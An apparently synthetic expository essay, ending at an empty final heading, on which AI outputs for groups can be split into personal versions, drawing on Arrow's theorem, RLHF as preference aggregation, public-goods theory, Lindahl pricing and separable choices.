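# Splitting shared AI outputs into individual versions, and where this fails

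## Giving each person their own version of an AI output

Personalization means adapting an AI system's output to one person's preferences or needs. A private chatbot, for example, can give short answers to someone who likes them. Many AI systems also work for several people at once, in meetings, households and offices. Some of their output could reach each person in a separate version, and some is the same for everybody. How far personalization can settle disagreements within a group depends on how much of the output can be split into separate versions.

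In a meeting of twelve people, one AI system might translate the discussion for each listener, write each participant a summary, edit the proposal that the group will send under a joint name, set the room temperature and choose the date of the next meeting. A French speaker and a Korean speaker can hear different translations of the same sentence. The finance officer can read a summary about costs while the engineer reads one about deadlines. In both tasks, the system uses a source (something the group shares, such as the speech or the transcript) to make a view (a version for one person). Splitting means replacing one output for the group with a view for each member.

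The proposal, the temperature and the date seem hard to split into individual versions. The proposal goes out with one text. The thermostat holds one setting, even if one participant wants 19 degrees and another wants 24. If half the group meets on Tuesday and the other half on Thursday, they have held two separate meetings. Each of these tasks has a common outcome, meaning a result that is the same for everyone it affects, however differently they value it. Some splitting may still be possible, since the system could send each participant a draft of the proposal in wording they like, and a heated chair warms only the person sitting in it.

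### Choosing one result for people who disagree

When people want different things but must share one outcome, choosing that outcome is called the aggregation problem. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of this problem, and its modern form goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published his impossibility theorem in the early 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the theorem concerns which procedures can turn people's preferences into one collective ordering of options such as policies, public projects or election candidates.

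Arrow looked for a procedure that meets four modest-sounding demands. It must work whatever rankings people submit. It must return a complete and consistent ranking, so that if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. And the group's ordering of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they place C. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four demands, meaning that the group ranking follows one person's preferences no matter what the others want. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual practical lesson that a group must relax the last demand to avoid a dictator. Many voting rules then become available.

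Those rules disagree with one another, however. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Read A, B and C as three possible dates for the next meeting:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a date two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the date with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and A then beats B 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the dates two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle: A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. Each date therefore wins under one of the three rules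 on the same ballots, and collecting the same rankings more carefully would not resolve the disagreement.

Developers of language models face this problem in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developers pool these comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives each reply y a single score r(y), so that the probability of a rater preferring y to another reply z is close to σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. If raters disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes, pooling averages out the mistakes. If they want different things, the score is a compromise between them, and the developers may never have decided what kind of compromise it should be.

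*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this compromise matches a Borda count if the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can score each reply independently. The model then ranks replies by the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers each one to a randomly drawn competitor. On the ballots above, it would put C first, although C was the favourite of fewer people than either of the others. Borda scoring favours what most people find acceptable, and the classic complaint is that bland answers therefore beat distinctive ones. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and score all replies with the same parameters, so they follow the Borda count less closely. Theorists have constructed cases in which one reply scores lower than another even though every rater prefers it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning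 For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimizes an implicit aggregation of their preferences rather than society's.

### The case for a model per person

One response is to stop aggregating preferences, as Gârbacea (2026) argues in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*.

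She begins by claiming that raters' disagreement is often real. A model asked to explain a technical concept can give a concise definition or a long explanation with examples, and can use formal notation or analogies. Different people are right to want different explanations.

Her second premise is that an average over such people fits hardly any of them. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, training on the average produces a direct model, which suits the 40 per cent badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea compares this to making one shoe size for all humans. She also appeals to Arrow, but concedes that his conditions do not transfer directly, because he dealt with rankings of separate options while RLHF fits continuous scores. She keeps the weaker claim that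 no way of merging conflicting preferences is neutral between values. The example of the 23 voters supports this weaker claim.

The third premise is technical: developers can fit a model to each user at an acceptable cost. They can do this with adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a shared model) or by putting the user's preferences in the prompt, for instance. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor, and gains of 15 to 30 per cent over non-personalized baselines on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks. Halpern and colleagues, however, consider a fully separate model for each user infeasible because each user supplies so little data. They describe methods that instead estimate where a user falls among a few shared patterns of preference. We should therefore expect less precision from a personal model, but the argument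 still holds.

From these premises Gârbacea concludes that personalization is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Users with unusual tastes get better service, and the majority keeps what it had. If she is right, the aggregation problem disappears for these users, because Arrow's theorem applies only when people need a shared ranking, which separate models make unnecessary.

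The conclusion also requires that one user's version have no effect on anyone else. Her main examples meet this condition. Tone, length, formality and technical depth each concern one reader and one reply, so a novice who gets a long explanation loses nothing if the engineer gets a terse one. In the meeting, the translations also meet the condition, and so do the summaries, at least at first sight. The thermostat does not, because even if the system learned exactly which temperature each of the twelve participants likes, it could set only one temperature for the room.

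Gârbacea does not propose to personalize everything. She sorts behaviour by its effects:

- Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise and language register have mainly internal effects, on the user alone, and are clearly appropriate to personalize.
- Value-laden topics, sensitive content, emotionally charged contexts and vulnerable users call for safeguards, such as transparency and the user's control over what the system has learned about them.
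- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties have external effects, and behaviour here must stay universal whatever the user prefers.

Requiring the same output for everyone works well for facts, because a fact does not depend on what anyone wants, so the requirement also settles what everyone should get. A room's temperature also affects other people, so by Gârbacea's principle it should be the same for everyone, but the principle doesn't determine whether it should be 19 degrees or 24. The boundaries of the categories raise the same difficulty, since they too apply to all users. Gârbacea would set them through transparent deliberation and procedures that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. This proposal is reasonable, but it is still a method of aggregation.

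### Decisions that affect more than one person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that alignment, the task of making an AI system respect human preferences, becomes a problem of social choice whenever the system's decisions affect more than one person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, makes the broader claim that current alignment methods are at their core systems for aggregating preferences.

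The broader claim covers two situations, and personalization can remove the need to aggregate preferences in only one of them. An assistant that talks to one person at a time still reflects an aggregate of many raters' preferences because its developers chose to train one model for all users, which they could choose not to do. A decision with a common outcome, such as the date of a meeting, requires aggregation however many models the developers train.

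Both situations occur in the experiments of Wojtowicz and colleagues. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome and that the questions in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model fitted to pooled ratings has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws one rater at random for each question and does what that rater would choose. They then estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model replies. The data on replies came from 2,387 annotators. Training on pooled ratings left some of them worse off than a coin toss between the two replies on offer would have, as did the rule that maximizes total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person limited these losses but reduced average welfare, and the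 reduction grew as the minimum rose.

The losses among the 2,387 annotators are a weak argument for better aggregation, because a reply usually has one reader and separate models might have prevented those losses. The kidney data are a stronger argument, because people who disagree about which patient should come first cannot each have their own allocation of the same kidney.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a version of the lottery that begins with full personalization. The developer fits an ideal model for every individual, then picks one at random to make the decision. Even though each person has a model that represents them perfectly, the group still needs a rule for choosing whose model to use. They note in the introduction that collecting preferences person by person leaves open how to combine them.

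In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues considered splitting, using the example of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant. If they disagree strongly, they can divide into groups that each go where they like. Similarly, a country could build an AI system on its own citizens' feedback. But the friends no longer eat together, and separate AI systems may conflict when they interact. Splitting is hardly an option if, for example, the US federal government wants a single system that will affect all citizens. Conitzer and colleagues write that adopting two would amount to splitting the country.

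### Assistants built around one user

Most current assistants have no good way to represent a group. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) uses the term "single-user assumption" for organizing an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) traces the assumption to the format of the training data. A standard chat template has one user role, and when several people speak, developers usually put all their messages in that role with names attached. RLHF then typically reduces preferences to one score.

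In Yang and colleagues' formal account, an assistant with one principal, a person whose goals it is supposed to serve, picks the action a with the highest utility u(a). With N principals there are N utility functions, and the assistant should maximize the weighted sum w₁U₁(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), within rules about authority and privacy. Whoever sets the weights is taking a position on the aggregation problem. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, tested whether 26 language models follow given rules, and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

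One of their tests resembles the last task of the meeting. Simulated users reveal their availability bit by bit, and the assistant succeeds if it finds a time that suits every required attendee. Some assistants failed to ask for missing information or settled on a time too early. The test checks only whether an assistant can find a time everyone can make, not how it chooses between two such times when people prefer different ones.

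Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, published between 2023 and September 2026, of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve others. They counted 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of these (27.1 per cent) and had only proposed one for another 70. Chen and colleagues found no response to the remaining 16. The review included only studies that reported a risk, and about half were preprints, so these counts describe the state of research and do not measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

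Researchers have built separate profiles and memories for each recognized speaker, filters that block bystanders' voices, and controls on who may see what. These all keep people apart, which is what personalized outputs need. For conflicting instructions, some systems rank people by authority. For collective planning, the only response anyone had tested was a way to get missing information from other participants. Chen and colleagues found no mechanism shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a plan that is both feasible and fair. Their cases include households whose members want different temperatures from one smart-home assistant. With a profile for each speaker, the assistant can track who wants which temperature, but someone still has to decide how to set the thermostat.

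Some property of the output itself must explain why the translation can be split and the thermostat cannot. Two listeners may differ over a good translation as sharply as over the heating, and there are twelve people in both cases, so neither disagreement nor the number of people accounts for the difference. Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects comes closer, but it doesn't explain why one person's choice of temperature reaches the others while one person's choice of translation does not. Economists have long sorted shared goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can keep people out, and those two properties are the obvious candidates to try.

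## What public-goods theory says about shared outputs

Economists call anything people can benefit from a good, including services and conditions such as clean air. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but both of them can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable when a supplier can keep people from using it at reasonable cost. A landowner can put up a fence, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which traces the rivalry criterion to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the excludability criterion to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

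Economists now usually reserve the term "public good" for goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable. Combining the two properties gives four types:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: food, clothes, reserved time on a processor | Club good: a film in a cinema, a transcript in a locked folder |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool resource: fish stocks, the bandwidth of an open wireless network | Public good: national defence, the text of a web page that anyone may copy |

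James Buchanan introduced the idea of a club good in 1965. Marciano (2021) explains in *James Buchanan* that a club's members share the cost of something non-rival and exclude everyone else. Most club goods stay non-rival only up to a point. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of a road so congested that one driver can enter only when another leaves, and lists crowding as one reason most clubs limit membership.

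A document that a team edits together is closer to a club good than to a pure public good. Every member can read the same text without using it up, but the document's owner can easily grant or refuse access, and crowding sets in when too many people edit the same paragraph.

In the meeting of twelve, the transcript and the joint proposal are therefore both club goods. The AI system can give each participant a different summary of the transcript, but the proposal goes out as a single text. Public goods also differ in this way. Each reader of an open web page can have it in their own language, but a country cannot give each resident a different level of national defence. A good's type alone therefore does not determine whether an AI system can split it.

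### Copying and exclusion

Non-rivalry makes splitting easier. The system can read the transcript once for each of the twelve summaries, and writing one summary leaves all the transcript's information available for the others. Each summary does use some processor time, which is rival, so twelve summaries take more of it than one.

Rivalry creates a separate conflict over how much each person gets. People can divide a tray of sandwiches and each eat the kind they like, but whoever takes three leaves fewer for the rest. A donated kidney is also rival, but it comes as a single unit, so the decision about who receives it is a common outcome even though economists class the kidney as a private good.

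Non-excludability doesn't prevent splitting either. Once copies of a web page circulate, its publisher can hardly keep anyone from reading it. But a reader's own software can still translate the page, enlarge the type or rewrite it for a beginner without changing what other readers see.

Exclusion determines who has access to a good, not what each person receives. If the joint proposal is protected by a password, everyone who has the password still reads the same words. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while others must buy a ticket for the stands. The organizers cannot show each ticket holder a different parade.

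Being able to exclude people can help a group that wants to split up. The twelve participants could form one club that meets at 19 degrees and another that meets at 24, like the friends who go to separate restaurants. But each club still has a single temperature, which its members may disagree about, so only a club with one member would avoid the aggregation problem.

### Equal consumption

Samuelson's 1954 article contains a more useful contrast. Let X be the total amount of a good and xᵢ the amount that person i consumes, in a group of n people. For a private good, the individual amounts add up to the total:

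X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

For what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person's amount equals the total:

X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

In a 1955 follow-up article, excerpted in KEI's *Social Goods*, he described the second relation as one of equality rather than summation. Twelve people in a room at 21 degrees all have 21 degrees, but if they share twelve bread rolls and one person takes two, ten are left for the other eleven.

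Neither equation has a term for exclusion. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* also leave it out. They define a public good as something a group decides on that enters more than one person's utility function. One of their examples is the temperature of a room that two people share.

Equality is easy to confuse with the other properties of shared goods. In *Public Goods* (Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2001), Garrett Cullity lists seven features that writers have used, usually in some combination, to define public goods. The table applies these features to a transcript from which every participant gets a personal summary, and to the meeting room's temperature.

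| Feature | Meaning | Transcript with personal summaries | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointness in supply | If one member of the group can have it, every other member can have it freely | Yes, among those with access | Yes |
| Non-excludability | Once anyone enjoys it, nobody can stop the others without excessive cost | No | Yes, inside the room |
| Jointness in consumption | One person's use leaves the same amount for others | Yes | Yes |
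| Non-rivalry | One person's enjoyment leaves the same benefit for others | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsoriness | Once anyone receives it, the others cannot avoid it without excessive cost | No | Yes, inside the room |
| Equality | If anyone receives it, everyone receives the same amount | For the transcript, not for the summaries | Yes |
| Indivisibility | It can have several consumers, and each consumes the whole output | For the transcript, not for the summaries | Yes |

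Some of these features imply others, as indivisibility implies jointness in consumption, but Cullity argues that no two of the seven are equivalent. For example, a painting shown at private viewings is indivisible, because each visitor sees the whole painting, but it is not in joint supply, because the owner can admit one person and refuse another.

In *Concerning Publicized Goods (or, the Promiscuity of the Public Goods Argument)*, Baltzly (2020) points out that crowding can make people enjoy a good less even when they all still consume the same quantity of it. If twelve people watch a film on a small screen, they all get the whole film, but some of them have a partly blocked view.

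The transcript and the temperature differ on non-excludability, compulsoriness, equality and indivisibility. The open web page example has already shown that non-excludability is not the obstacle to individual versions. Compulsoriness is not the obstacle either, because anyone can leave a film in a cinema, but everyone who stays watches the same cut. That leaves equality and indivisibility, which for the recipient both mean here that everyone gets the same result.

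Economists' equations concern amounts, but AI outputs more often differ in content. A French and a Korean translation, for example, may be equally long. For AI outputs, "equal consumption" therefore has to mean that everyone receives the same version as well as the same quantity.

### When people cannot decline

Samuelson's concept of a public good includes goods that people can choose not to consume. His 1955 example was an outdoor circus, provided for each person "to enjoy or not, according to his tastes". The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter, because it requires that nobody can opt out of the good once it exists. For example, people who want less national defence must still live with the level their country has chosen.

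Equal consumption does more harm when people cannot decline the shared output, because being free to decline limits how much a bad choice can hurt them. Suppose the system writes one summary of the meeting for all twelve participants and the engineer finds it useless. She can leave it unread and be no worse off than if nobody had written it. She cannot opt out of the room's temperature, so if the thermostat is set to 24 degrees and she wants 19, she may be worse off than with no heating at all.

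That floor depends on how good the alternative is. An employee who must attend the meeting can't leave to escape the room's temperature. A participant can decline to read the joint proposal, but the proposal still commits the group, and her name is still on it.

### One source, unequal benefits

Equal consumption needs one more refinement, because people often get different things from a good they share. Buchanan's 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, on Econlib, gives the example of a fire station that is closer to A's house than to B's. Both share the station, but A is better protected. Buchanan therefore applies equal availability to the unit produced, here the fire station, and allows the benefits people draw from it to differ widely. A single insect repellent could even protect one neighbour from mosquitoes and another from ticks.

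The transcript fits this description because all participants share one source, and the finance officer's summary differs from the engineer's. The fire station also fits it, even though the town's fire protection is not personalized.

Let S be the transcript and xᵢ what person i receives. Then xᵢ = fᵢ(S), where fᵢ is how the system summarizes the transcript for that person, and the system can choose a different fᵢ for each participant. For the fire station at location L, xᵢ = fᵢ(L), where fᵢ depends on where person i's house stands, which the town cannot change. The town can choose only L, which is the same for everyone.

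A heated room is like the fire station. The participant beside the window feels colder than the one beside the radiator because of where they sit, but the thermostat still has only one setting. An output can't be split into individual versions when everyone shares the thing being chosen, even if they benefit from it differently.

Buchanan saw that shared production creates a further choice, which he called the mix. A police force can train mainly to control street riots, which helps owners of shop windows, or mainly to catch safecrackers, which helps people who keep cash at home. Both groups share the same force. A single summary of the meeting poses the same problem. If it is limited to 300 words, every sentence about costs leaves less room for deadlines, and the participants can disagree about the balance. Giving each person a separate summary removes the need to agree on one mix.

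Many outputs combine shared and individual parts. The joint proposal has one agreed wording, but each participant can choose the text size on their own screen. Economists soon raised a similar point about Samuelson's theory. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts how Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that highways, libraries and many other government services do not fit the definition of a collective good, since each user would often be better off if others stayed away. Samuelson accepted this and said that he had described an extreme case, and that a good that does not fit one extreme need not fit the other.

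### How technology and rules change a good

A good can change type over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which was a public good when broadcasters could not easily stop anyone from tuning in. Digital technology has since made exclusion practical, so a broadcaster can run a station as a club good. All its subscribers still hear the same programme at the same moment.

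Music from a loudspeaker reaches everyone in an office, including those who would prefer silence. With headphones, each person can hear their own music or none, so consumption is no longer equal or compulsory. Encryption, by contrast, changes only who can listen. A technology makes splitting possible when it replaces one shared result with several individual ones, as all devices that divide a shared space do.

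Rules can make a good private or public. Land is excludable largely because courts enforce the owner's right to it, since a fence alone keeps out few determined people. Baltzly uses the term "publicized goods" for public goods created by policy. He argues that wireless internet access is ordinarily a private good, but that guaranteeing everyone access creates a new public good.

Policy can also create equal consumption. The chair of the meeting might insist that all twelve participants read the same summary, although the system could easily write twelve. The summary would then be a common outcome because of the chair's rule, which the chair could withdraw. No such decision could give twelve people in one heated room a different temperature each. When a group says that an output must be the same for everyone, it helps to ask whether this is due to the nature of the output or to somebody's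 decision.

### Personal prices for a common amount

If people must share one amount, they can still pay different prices for it. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl developed this idea in 1919.

Suppose three departments of a company are about to publish a joint report, and an AI service will check its claims for 9 euros an hour. There is only one report, so each hour of checking benefits all three departments. A department's marginal benefit is what one more hour would be worth to it. After q hours of checking, this falls to 12 − q euros for the legal department, 9 − q for research and 6 − q for sales.

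The efficient number of hours follows from a condition that Samuelson made famous: the sum of everyone's marginal benefits must equal the marginal cost. *Public Goods and Private Goods* explains it with two flatmates choosing the size of their flat. If together they would give up more money for another square metre than it costs in rent, both can gain by taking a larger flat and dividing the extra rent suitably. If together they would give up less, both can gain from a smaller one. For the three departments, the condition is

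(12 − q) + (9 − q) + (6 − q) = 9

so q = 6. Without an agreement, they would buy less. The legal department would pay for three hours by itself, because the next hour would then be worth less to it than 9 euros. The other two would pay for nothing and use the checked report anyway, which economists call free riding.

Splitting the cost equally, at 3 euros an hour each, does not produce agreement. Each department wants more hours until its marginal benefit has fallen to 3 euros, so legal asks for nine hours, research for six and sales for three. Lindahl's solution is to charge each department its own marginal benefit at the efficient amount:

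| Department | Marginal benefit | Hours wanted at 3 euros | Personal price | Hours wanted at personal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 12 − q | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Research | 9 − q | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sales | 6 − q | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The personal prices add up to 9 euros, which covers the cost, and all three departments now want six hours. Under Lindahl's scheme, buyers receive the same quantity at different prices. Buchanan also favoured individual prices. As Marciano reports, he held that a uniform price works for private goods because people can adjust how much they buy, which they cannot do with a public good.

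Lindahl's scheme personalizes what each person pays, because everyone must receive the same output. It shows that people who share an outcome need not be in conflict if something else can differ between them and they care about it enough.

### The incentive to misreport

The scheme works only if someone knows each department's marginal benefits, and the departments have a reason to lie about them. If all three tell the truth, the legal department pays 36 euros for six hours of checking that are worth 54 euros to it, a surplus of 18. If it reports a marginal benefit of 9 − q instead of 12 − q while the others stay honest, the reported marginal benefits sum to 24 − 3q, and the efficient amount appears to be five hours. The legal department's price per hour falls from 6 euros to 4. It then pays 20 euros for five hours that are actually worth 47.50 to it, so its surplus rises to 27.50.

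This leaves the other two departments worse off. The hourly price rises from 3 euros to 4 for research and from nothing to 1 euro for sales. Each department's surplus falls from 18 euros to 12.50, and the combined surplus of all three departments falls by 1.50 euros. The legal department would do best with a bigger lie, reporting 4.8 − q. This would cut the checking to 3.6 hours and its own hourly price to 1.20 euros, giving it a surplus of 32.40 euros. The combined surplus would then be about 45 euros, down from 54 under honest reporting.

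Samuelson thought this problem ruled out any decentralized pricing of public goods. He wrote, in a passage that Marciano quotes, that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Someone buying bread in a large market gains nothing by pretending to want less, because they go home with less bread and pay the same price per loaf.

Economists have designed procedures that reward honesty, such as the Groves-Clarke mechanism. Each person submits a bid for a project, which should equal what the project is worth to them minus their share of the cost. If the bids add up to zero or more, the project goes ahead, and each person receives a side payment equal to the sum of everybody else's bids, or pays a tax if that sum is negative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a project has a net value of 25 to Sally and −24 to Bob. The bids sum to 1, so the project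 goes ahead. Bob receives 25, Sally pays 24, and each ends up with a gain of 1. As long as the others are honest, each person's gain equals the project's total net value to the group, so nobody benefits from distorting the decision.

Getting people to be honest this way is expensive. In the example, an outsider has to contribute 1 to balance the payments. If the project were worth 25 to both Bob and Sally, each would receive 25 and the outsider would have to contribute 50. Other versions avoid paying people but waste some of the group's money.

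People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. In a typical public-goods experiment, ten students each receive 10 euros and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Purely selfish players contribute nothing, because they get back only 20 cents of each euro they put in. But total contributions usually lie between 40 and 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall when the game is repeated and rise when players can talk face to face. Buchanan also expected people to cooperate more in small groups than in large ones, because they can see how their behaviour affects others. A weekly meeting of twelve colleagues is small in this sense. But the experiments measure gifts of money, so they are only indirect evidence about whether colleagues would report their preferences truthfully.

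### Where no money changes hands

An AI system that sets a thermostat or chooses a meeting date normally charges nobody. Without a price, it cannot get people to want the same amount. If the company paid for all the checking of the joint report, no department would have a reason to consider the 9 euros. Legal would ask for twelve hours, research for nine and sales for six, because each would keep adding hours until another was worth nothing to it.

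The legal department understated its interest because a higher report would have raised its price. When reports don't affect the charge, people tend to exaggerate instead. Suppose three people want 19, 22 and 24 degrees and the system sets the average, 21.7. The third person can get exactly 24 by claiming to want 31. The first can respond with an absurdly low figure, and the average soon reflects who exaggerates most.

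The system could instead choose the middle of the requested values, 22. Claiming to want 31 would then change nothing, because nobody can pull the middle value towards their own favourite by exaggerating. But this rule ignores how much people care. Someone who would be slightly more comfortable at 24 counts as much as someone whom the wrong setting would make ill. Lindahl's prices take such differences into account, but they rely on people to report how much they care, which tempts them to lie.

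An AI assistant might try to avoid the questions by estimating from a person's past behaviour how strongly they feel. People who know about the estimate can still change their behaviour to influence it. Buchanan raised a more basic objection to such estimates long before AI assistants existed. He asked how much a housewife would give to have the smoke that dirties her laundry removed from the air. Until she faces that choice, he argued, any figure from an outside observer is almost wholly arbitrary. He may have overstated this, since past choices carry some information about later ones. But someone who has never had to give anything up for a warmer room has left little evidence of how much they value the warmth, and an assistant that assigns it a value is itself making part of the group's decision.

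## When one choice for a group breaks into separate choices

Nobody gains by exaggerating, and an assistant need not weigh one person's comfort against another's, if a group can decide each person's part of an outcome separately. A choice of this kind is separable. It has to meet two conditions:

- Free combination: every combination of individual versions is possible, so one person's version never limits what another can have.
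- Private concern: each person cares only about their own version.

The personal summaries of a meeting nearly meet both conditions, free combination and private concern. The system can write the finance officer a page about costs regardless of what it writes for the engineer, and the engineer normally has no stake in what the finance officer reads. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, call outcomes that combine freely "Cartesian" and preferences with private concern "selfish", a technical term that doesn't imply greed. Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects matches private concern but leaves out free combination.

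### Giving everyone their favourite

If both conditions hold, one outcome is best for everybody. To prove this, let Xᵢ be the set of versions that person i could receive, and let xᵢ* be the one that i likes best.

1. The combination (x₁*, x₂*, …, xₙ*), in which everyone gets their favourite, is possible because versions combine freely.
2. Take any other combination (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ). Person i likes xᵢ* at least as much as yᵢ, since xᵢ* is i's favourite.
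3. Person i cares only about their own version, so i likes the whole combination of favourites at least as much as the other combination.
4. The same holds for every person, so nobody prefers any other combination.

The proof doesn't depend on a voting rule or a measure of how strongly people feel. Three rules each picked a different meeting date for the 23 voters, but a date that all the voters ranked first would have won under every rule. It is also safe for people to report their preferences honestly, because each person's report affects only the version they receive.

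The argument assumes that people have a favourite. Someone who always wants more bread has no favourite amount if the supply is unlimited. Summaries rarely raise this problem, because making a summary longer eventually makes it worse.

### What remains of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem can still hold when people receive separate versions. Le Breton and Weymark review decades of attempts to escape the theorem by restricting it to realistic economic preferences, and most of these attempts fail. They prove one result, due to Bordes and Le Breton, that assumes both free combination and private concern. If people's preferences about their own versions can also vary enough, any procedure that meets Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions still makes somebody a dictator.

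Arrow's theorem still applies because it concerns rankings of all outcomes, including those in which people don't get their favourites. Suppose a system offers the 23 voters three packages of individual summaries, A, B and C, and each voter would get a different summary from each package. A voter can prefer their three summaries in any order, and so can rank the packages in any order. The voters' ballots might match the ones they cast for the meeting dates and produce the same cycle of majorities. The theorem applies to these three packages as it would to any three options. Proofs for larger sets of outcomes usually link many such groups of three. If two groups have two packages in common, the same person must be the dictator in both.

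A group that can give everyone their favourite doesn't need to rank packages A, B and C, because everyone agrees on something at least as good. The ranking would matter only if the favourites became unavailable, for example if a fault meant the system could deliver only those three.

The theorem has exceptions when preferences are less varied. Kalai and Ritz (1980), in *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions*, worked out exactly which families of selfish preferences permit a procedure without a dictator. Whether such a procedure exists does not depend on the number of people, as long as there are at least two.

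The exceptions can be unattractive. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule for two people, here Ann and Bob, who may each receive some goods or nothing. The rule ranks outcomes in which both receive something first, in Bob's order of preference. Outcomes in which only Ann receives something come next, in Ann's order, followed by those in which only Bob does, in Bob's order. The outcome in which both get nothing comes last. Bob is not a dictator, because the rule ranks outcomes in which only Ann receives something above those in which only he does, and he prefers the reverse. But he decides every comparison between outcomes in which both receive something.

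### One state for all, and scarce resources

A shared thermostat doesn't allow free combination at all. If twelve people could each choose among three temperatures independently, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. A single heating system allows only the three in which everyone gets the same temperature.

Scarcity rules out fewer combinations. Suppose an AI system has 24 minutes of processor time to write the meeting's summaries. A thorough summary takes three minutes and a quick one takes one. Any one participant can have a thorough summary, but writing them for all twelve would take 36 minutes. The system could write six thorough summaries and six quick ones, but the group would then have to decide who gets which.

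Le Breton and Weymark also discuss allocating indivisible objects, such as parking spaces or rooms in a student residence. There are as many objects as people, and each person receives one and cares only about that one. With four or more people, no procedure for ranking the assignments can meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator. With three people, a rule can avoid a dictator because the six possible assignments fall into two groups of three, and the rule can follow one person's preferences within the first group and another person's within the second.

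A group can often deal with scarcity more simply by dividing the resource before anyone chooses. Each participant could get two minutes of processor time and decide how the system should spend them. The choice is then separable again, since one person's instructions don't affect what another's two minutes can produce. Someone content with a quick summary could give their spare minute to a colleague who wants a thorough one. The group still has to agree on the shares, but not on what each summary contains.

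### Effects on other people

Free combination can hold while private concern fails. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of alignment that differ in this situation. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organization that runs it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, which include the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are the effects of a choice on people other than the chooser.

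In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximizes users' engagement with a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization and leaves it running. Direct alignment succeeds because the system does what Mark wants, but social alignment fails because of the polarization. The example is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence about real platforms, but it shows that externalities can persist when all users already have their own version of the output, as people on social networks do.

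Personal choice can even leave everyone worse off. In an invented example, twelve colleagues each choose between a calm news feed and an inflammatory one. The inflammatory feed gives its reader 3 more points than the calm one, but it makes the reader worse company, which takes 1 point from each of the other eleven. Whatever the others do, each person gains 3 points by switching to the inflammatory feed. If all twelve switch, each gains 3 points from their own switch and loses 11 from the others', ending up 8 points worse off than if everyone had kept the calm feed. Step 3 of the proof fails here because a person who likes their own feed best may still dislike the combination of everyone's favourites.

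The twelve colleagues need something that binds all of them, such as an agreement to keep the calm feed. A better model of each user would not help. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that social alignment generally requires governance through social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves. Their ideal is a function that measures the welfare of society as a whole, but they consider this unattainable in practice and propose a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. That would be enough for the news feeds, because all twelve people prefer twelve calm feeds to twelve inflammatory ones. It would not settle a case in which some people were better off overall with the inflammatory feeds.

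### How different should three summaries be?

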